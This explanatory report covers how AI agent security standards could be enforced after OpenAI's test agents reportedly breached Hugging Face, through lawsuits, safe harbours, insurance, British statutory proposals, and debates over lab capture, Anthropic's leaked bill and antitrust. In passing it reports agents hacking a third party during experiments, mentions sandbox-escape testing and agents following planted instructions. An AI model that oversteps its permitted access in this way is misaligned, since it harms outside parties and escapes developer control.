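A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the group relies on a state rule, also in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". A developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the rule doesn't make it liable for everything an agent does. The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin,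 *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI considers the suit meritless.

An older class action, which did not involve an agent, is a more ordinary test of the standard of care. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that a California resident sued both companies in December 2025 after hackers took users' names, email addresses and other data. The claims include negligence and breach of an implied contract (Top Class Actions, 2025). To decide the negligence claim, a court would have to ask what a reasonable company does to protect such data, and security standards are obvious evidence. Nobody has yet had to answer that question for agents, and a settlement in any of these cases could leave it open.

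### Safe harbours

Under a safe harbour, a company knows in advance what will protect it. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives companies a defence against lawsuits that blame a data breach on poor security. The company must have and follow a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework, such as ISO 27001's family of standards or NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The burden of proof is on the company. The defence covers negligence and similar claims, but not breach of contract.

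Ohio also lists the payment card standard, but only in combination with another framework. When a framework is revised, companies generally have a year to comply with the new version. This keeps the law reasonably current without a new vote in the legislature.

States have written the payment card security standard into law in different ways. Minnesota copied one requirement, the ban on storing certain card data, into a 2007 law and made businesses that violate it reimburse banks for their costs after a data breach. Nevada instead requires businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of the whole standard. When the card companies' council revises the standard, the legal duty in Nevada changes too, without a vote by elected officials.

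A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 lets a company avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or "another nationally or internationally recognized" risk framework. A consortium could try to get its agent standard recognised under that wording.

A safe harbour risks partly undoing *The T.J. Hooper*. If Congress had protected tug owners who followed their association's rules, and those rules had left out radios, the owners would have won. A safe harbour based on today's agent documents could have the same effect. OpenAI had sandboxes and network controls in July 2026, so it could have argued that it "reasonably conformed" to a general principle of limiting what agents can do. A safe harbour makes more sense if its standard includes tests that a careless company would fail, and if it protects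 only the experiments and products that an auditor has examined.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. A furniture maker's bank, for example, could refuse to let the company's agent connect unless it had its own login and a current certificate from AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents. If the furniture maker agreed and then let the certificate lapse, the bank could cut it off or sue for its losses. The bank would have to prove only that the furniture maker broke the contract, not that it was careless.

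Governments are the customers with the most leverage. In November 2025 the US Defense Department began putting cybersecurity certification into its contracts, based on 110 requirements that NIST wrote as guidance. Contractors already had to meet those requirements and score themselves. One of them, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of 110, but a consultant it later hired put its actual score at −142. The company took almost a year to correct its reported score, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had defrauded the government. Government contracts could set similar terms for AI agents, though a department would first need a standard specific enough to score against.

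*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could certify the firms that qualify, which would give government departments a list of suppliers to use. This would create demand for good auditors before any law required an audit.

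Insurers can make meeting a standard a condition of cover or of payment. The Canadian city of Hamilton learned in 2025 that its insurer would not pay for a ransomware attack that had cost the city about C$18 million, because the city hadn't fully introduced the multi-factor authentication its policy required. The voice company ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its AI agents in February 2026 on the basis of an AIUC-1 certificate. Armilla, which sells AI cover with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, offers a policy that pays when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

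Other insurers are limiting their cover for AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI harm from ordinary liability policies. A deployer whose renewed policy has such a clause may have to buy separate cover, and the insurer selling it can decide which tests the agent must pass. This could spread an agent standard quickly among small firms, if insurers see enough claims to learn which precautions work.

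Contracts work badly when the stronger party writes the terms. A furniture maker may have to meet a bank's demands, but it can't make many of its own to OpenAI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report, concludes that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot or prevent harm. Contracts also don't protect third parties such as Hugging Face, which had no agreement with OpenAI about how OpenAI should run its tests.

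### Why British MPs want statutory powers

The gap for outsiders is much of the reason for wanting a law. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that they were not.

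The committee praises the AI Security Institute's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anything will happen when it disagrees with a company about whether a model is safe. The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. It lists ten gaps in British policy and wants, among other things, legal powers to access models, compulsory incident reports, power to halt a deployment, and a general duty on developers to prevent harm.

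The committee had a recent example of the limits of voluntary access. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked frontier labs in September to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Britain regained access after 17 days. The labs may have been as willing to cooperate as before, but an arrangement based on goodwill could not guarantee access when another government objected.

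A British law might not have solved that problem either. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British inspectors. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give it real influence over products, but much less over an experiment in California that never becomes a product. The committee therefore also wants an international convention, and doesn't think any single approach would be enough.

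### When to fix a standard in law

Enforcement is most valuable where a company's precautions protect other people, because voluntary codes have done worst there. A law can also bind companies that refuse to join a consortium. But legislators may make a weak or outdated standard compulsory, and companies may stop improving once they meet it. How serious these risks are depends on exactly what the law specifies.

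| What the law fixes | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement | Minnesota's ban on storing card data | Easy to test and enforce | Goes out of date |
| The current version of an outside standard | Nevada's card law | Updates itself | A private body can weaken it |
| The company's own framework | SB 53 | Fits each company | Rewards vague promises |
| Reasonable care | Negligence law | Can demand more than the whole industry does | Companies learn the answer only after harm |

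Writing most technical controls for agents into a statute seems unwise. A law that copied the Model Context Protocol's login rules in March 2025 would have locked in a registration method that was no longer the preferred option by November.

Duties to report serious incidents, let inspectors in and stop a dangerous test go out of date much more slowly than technical requirements because they don't depend on how an agent works. They are also the duties a voluntary group is least able to impose. A legislature could put them in the statute and have a regulator approve particular versions of a technical standard, each with an expiry date. If a version wasn't renewed, companies would lose the protection of having followed it but would still owe reasonable care. The expiry dates would give the group a reason to keep improving the standard, although the regulator would need staff who could tell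 a real improvement from a cosmetic one.

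## Do consortium standards let the largest companies write the rules?

Most of the people who could tell a real improvement in agent security from a cosmetic one work for companies that build agents. Groups that write standards need their help, and so do regulators that have to approve them. Large companies therefore write much of the text, but this alone doesn't show that they have skewed it in their favour. So far, there is little evidence that they have done so with agent standards. The best-documented case of a lab drafting rules in its own favour is a bill that Anthropic wrote for Congress, not a consortium standard.

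Critics also disagree about the risk. Smaller developers worry that the labs will write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, while safety advocates worry that the rules will be too weak to restrain those companies.

### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a company has far more at stake in a rule than any one customer does. Part of his evidence was that American states in the early 1930s tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks and where trucks competed less with railways.

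Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* why a company might want a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs its rivals more, the company can gain more from higher prices or new customers than it spends on complying.

Suppose a standard for agents requires yearly attack tests that cost $2 million regardless of the developer's size. That is 4% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $50 million and 0.004% for one that brings in $50 billion. If both would otherwise keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the tests take 40% of the smaller company's profit. The larger company would recover the cost by winning $20 million in new sales, less than half of the smaller company's revenue.

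However, even worthwhile tests required in good faith would fall hardest on small developers, because attacking an agent properly takes about as long whoever built it. It would be more suspicious if a cheaper test, costing $200,000, found nearly all the same flaws and the large members voted it down without a good reason.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that scholars often infer capture just because an industry gained from a rule. They ask for a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry intended this and did something that plausibly caused it. This test is hard to meet for agent standards because there is no agreement on how secure an agent should be, and companies rarely write down that they want a weak rule.

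### Interviews and head counts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies affect what problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others, which put their concerns closer to those of the safety advocates than to those of the small developers.

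The study usefully lists channels of influence, but it reports opinions. It doesn't trace a company's request into the final text of a rule, so it can't show how often these channels change a rule.

Members who set a consortium's agenda could easily influence an agent standard by choosing what it measures. If the standard scores agents on how often they resist planted instructions, the labs with the most researchers would probably score highest. It could instead check whether agents hold permissions they don't need, a problem that a small developer might fix in an afternoon. Both tests measure a real part of security, so a member could push in good faith for the one that favors it.

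*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, which is a reason to doubt the small developers' fear. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more pessimistic about AI, because lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it. Both could be right, since a company whose engineers explain the technology to everyone else may get convenient rules without lobbying for them.

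The best head count covers the formal European committee that is writing standards for the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that the process is heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The campaign group counted 143 committee members, and *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) puts the industry's share at 55%, or about 79 people. Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei are among the companies represented, according to *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*.

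This evidence shows who has access but not how they used it. In formal standards bodies, national members vote on the finished texts, and the companies involved have different interests, since those that buy AI systems may want stricter rules than those that sell them. Consortia have fewer safeguards, because companies often hold every vote. Membership fees are also not the only barrier to taking part. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that Big Tech staff spend up to 80 hours a week on standards meetings, presumably across several people, while small firms and civil society groups lack the money and time.

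Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about secrecy seems stronger than its head count. It objected that the committee published neither its members' names nor its minutes. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standards work and that each meeting opens with a reminder of the code of conduct, but a reminder doesn't let outsiders check members' conduct. Without minutes, nobody can find out who asked for a weaker clause, which is the most important evidence for Carpenter and Moss's test. The European Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry.

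### Cohere's charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading labs a cartel on 13 September 2026, two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan for a joint standards body. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects that a few dominant companies would write them for everyone while also asking for relief from competition law. The Canadian Press reported the same view in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

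Gomez's best precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 the US markets regulator gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they graded, and later gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. The labs' authority would similarly certify outside auditors, so whether new auditors can qualify matters a great deal.

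The history is a bit more complicated than Gomez's version, because the regulator did recognise four more agencies, but mergers had reduced the number to three again by the end of 2000. More competition might not have helped much, because a bond issuer could have chosen whichever agency gave the most generous ratings. An authority that certified many auditors would need to stop labs from similarly choosing the most lenient one.

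Cohere has a stake in this because it sells models that customers can run on their own systems, and a standard written around models that never leave a lab's servers could hurt it. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that the company also signed an open letter, shared by Nvidia's chief executive, in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That stake explains why Gomez spoke up, but his objection could still be right.

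But it is too early to claim that the largest companies have captured the authority. It hasn't published a rule, so nobody can show that its rules have moved away from the public interest. Gomez's essay is more useful as a warning about what to look for in the authority's charter, such as how much a small developer must pay and whether it gets a vote.

### The labs' case for shared rules

The labs mainly argue that a careful company shouldn't lose business to a careless one. According to Constantin (2026) in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, the body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July could have slowed the whole industry if necessary. 葉 (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* that it would also have included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It is unclear whether the labs' later plan still includes them.

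One strategist quoted by 葉 expected an industry consortium to reflect its members' interests, because members tend to dominate working groups. He still preferred an imperfect standard now to a perfect one later for matters such as agent identity. This seems right for identity, where a lab has little to gain from a biased format. It is less convincing for a pass mark, because a lab that falls just short has to delay a product.

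The labs have sometimes asked for stricter rules than a standards body of their own would impose. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply wants to avoid regulation, but the company could still want to burden its rivals. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts that a large company may welcome strict rules that do so.

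The industries Stigler studied mostly got what they wanted, but the AI labs so far have not. The Trump administration didn't adopt the executive order that would have put the labs' authority under supervision. Amodei publicly appealed again for federal rules shortly before 1 December, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

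### Open and closed models

Cohere's dispute with the labs is partly about business models. A lab with a closed model keeps it on its own servers, while the developer of an open-weight model loses control of every downloaded copy. Because of this difference, a single sentence in a standard can favour either side.

| Invented requirement | Who finds it easier |
|---|---|
| "The developer shall be able to switch the model off for every user." | Closed developers, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy |
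| "Any qualified tester shall be able to examine the model's weights." | Open developers, because they have already published the weights |
| "The agent's software shall block any payment that a person has not approved." | Neither |

The first two requirements could both improve security, so a standards group should name the risk each one addresses and accept other ways of dealing with that risk. For example, if the risk is that a dangerous agent keeps running, a company using an open model could prove that it can shut down its own copy.

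Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance leans the opposite way from the labs' authority, and Nvidia gains when more companies buy chips to run models themselves. Nearly 40 companies backed the alliance at launch, including SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing, and Muncaster (2026) writes in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that it isn't clear why. Their absence is poor evidence of capture by the labs, because as outsiders they had less chance to weaken the alliance's draft on incident reporting. The alliance may have its own bias, but the draft asks members to report incidents whether their models are open or closed.

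John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Muncaster that many new AI security groups are trying to set standards before governments legislate. This motive is plausible and can have good results. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups, which suggests that companies cleaned up partly to avoid new laws. The public loses if a voluntary standard achieves much less than the law it prevents. To show that this has happened with AI agents, one would have to compare a standard with a bill that failed because of it, and nobody seems to have found such a case.

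### Anthropic's draft bill

Federal law could also override state rules (preemption). In June, OpenAI published a framework for regulating frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the framework specified preemption far more fully than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. Anthropic published its own framework eight days later and then turned it into a draft bill, which it circulated privately in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

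Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, independent evaluators would check the labs' models, and a lab could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that no other agency could suspend a model and that the bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

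Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The fullest criticism is by Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and it has four main parts:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards and require licences. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.
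- The court would have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.
- State courts and legislatures could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.
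- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim also says Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on labs' security and containment failures. Both would override many of the same state laws, so preemption alone doesn't set Anthropic's draft apart.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the text didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised to make clearer that states could still regulate evaluators and a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended the role of the courts because the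 power to halt a model is open to abuse, but accepted that the bar mustn't be so high that the government never uses that power. He also wrote that it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds.

Mowshowitz was not satisfied and argued that the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone. He also noted that the government's only source of information inside a lab might be an evaluator the lab had chosen.

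This dispute comes closer than any other current one to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The FRONTIER Act is a reasonable benchmark for the public interest, and the draft is weaker than the Act on evaluators and on blocking models. Intent is harder to establish. Hashim thinks that Anthropic was protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch", which would be self-interested but not unreasonable. That fear explains the court hearing better than the lack of required qualifications for evaluators, though a hostile administration could abuse licensing too. Amodei later said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone further than it should have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

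The draft also hasn't changed any law. At most it was an attempt at capture, which the leak made much harder.

### What antitrust law can stop

American courts have heard claims that companies used private standards against competitors. Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner that twice failed to get the American Gas Association's seal. The association's members included competing burner makers and gas utilities, and the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. Radiant claimed that the tests were not objective. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed because an agreement to refuse gas to a competitor's customers could break antitrust law. The Court didn't decide whether the tests were fair.

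*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a few volunteers can use a standard against a competitor. Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler when the water ran low. An executive of McDonnell & Miller, the leading seller of such devices, was vice-chairman of the society's boiler subcommittee. He and the chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device like Hydrolevel's met its code. The chairman then wrote the society's answer, which implied that the device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. So a consortium has a strong reason to watch who interprets its standard, as well as who votes on it.

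*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose after makers of steel tubing for electrical wires tried to keep a plastic rival out of a widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its 1980 meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's appeals body found that the steel makers had got around its rules but not broken them. The steel makers argued that this was a form of lobbying, since many governments adopted the code as law. Companies can generally lobby a legislature for selfish reasons without breaking antitrust law, but the Supreme Court ruled that this protection didn't cover packing a private association's meeting.

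Anthropic's bill was therefore probably safe from an antitrust suit, while a similar deal that labs could carry out on their own authority might not be. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged slowdown could have harmed paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's comment that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Neither comment proves an agreement, and Altman could have meant that OpenAI would slow down alone.

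The companies have also asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety rules and an exemption at once. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

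How much a standard restricts competition depends largely on what the labs agree to do. A shared rule that someone must try to break out of a sandbox before agents run in it would restrict competition very little. An agreement not to train larger models for six months would limit what the companies sell, much as a cartel does, even if it also made everyone safer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can distinguish between the two. The law probably can at the extremes. For plans in between, a group can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge them.

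Antitrust suits are slow. Hydrolevel waited about 11 years from the letter to the Supreme Court's ruling and went out of business in the meantime. Antitrust suits also do little about the safety advocates' fear that a standard will be too weak, because a standard that is too weak for everyone doesn't shut out a competitor who could sue.

### Remedies

Publishing drafts is the easiest remedy. A consortium could release each version, name the member behind every change, and answer each objection in writing. It could withhold details that would help an attacker. If the labs' bills had gone through such a process, critics could have read Anthropic's without a leak. Publishing drafts helps less if nobody outside the industry has time to read them.

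Public money could pay for that time. The EU already funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment in European standards work, although these groups don't get a vote in the committees that write the AI standards. Scaling fees by revenue would also help small developers. If the two companies in the earlier example split their combined $4 million testing bill in proportion to revenue, the smaller one would pay about $4,000 instead of $2 million. The larger one would pay nearly twice as much as before, but still less than 0.01% of its revenue.

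Balanced voting is the most direct answer to packed meetings. A consortium could cap each interest group at a third of the votes, as ANSI's test for safety standards does, and count companies under common ownership as one member. It would have to define the groups carefully. Giving small developers half the votes would protect them from the labs, but not necessarily the public, because small developers may want weak rules too.

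Rival consortia are useful when one group's rules shut people out. If the labs' authority required a method that only closed models could use, the Open Secure AI Alliance could publish an alternative and let buyers choose. But developers may pick the easier standard, just as Bullock expects labs to pick the easier auditor. Rivalry should work better for technical methods than for minimum levels of security, where it matters more that everyone meets the same standard.

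Appeals need to go to people outside the group. By the time Hydrolevel complained, the McDonnell & Miller executive had become chairman of the subcommittee that reviewed its case. He stepped aside for that discussion but still helped write the society's reply. A consortium for AI agents could send appeals to a panel with no ties to its members and require a decision within, say, 60 days. The panel should be able to consider whether a requirement serves a security purpose, because the steel makers in *Allied Tube* won an appeal that was limited to procedure.

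Safety advocates need more than a fair process among developers, which can still produce a weak standard. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that G7 governments accept AI companies' proposal for a shared standards framework, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. For agents, some of these outside participants should be organisations that bear the risk without selling the product. Hugging Face, for example, would have had good reason to vote for strict limits on other companies' experiments.
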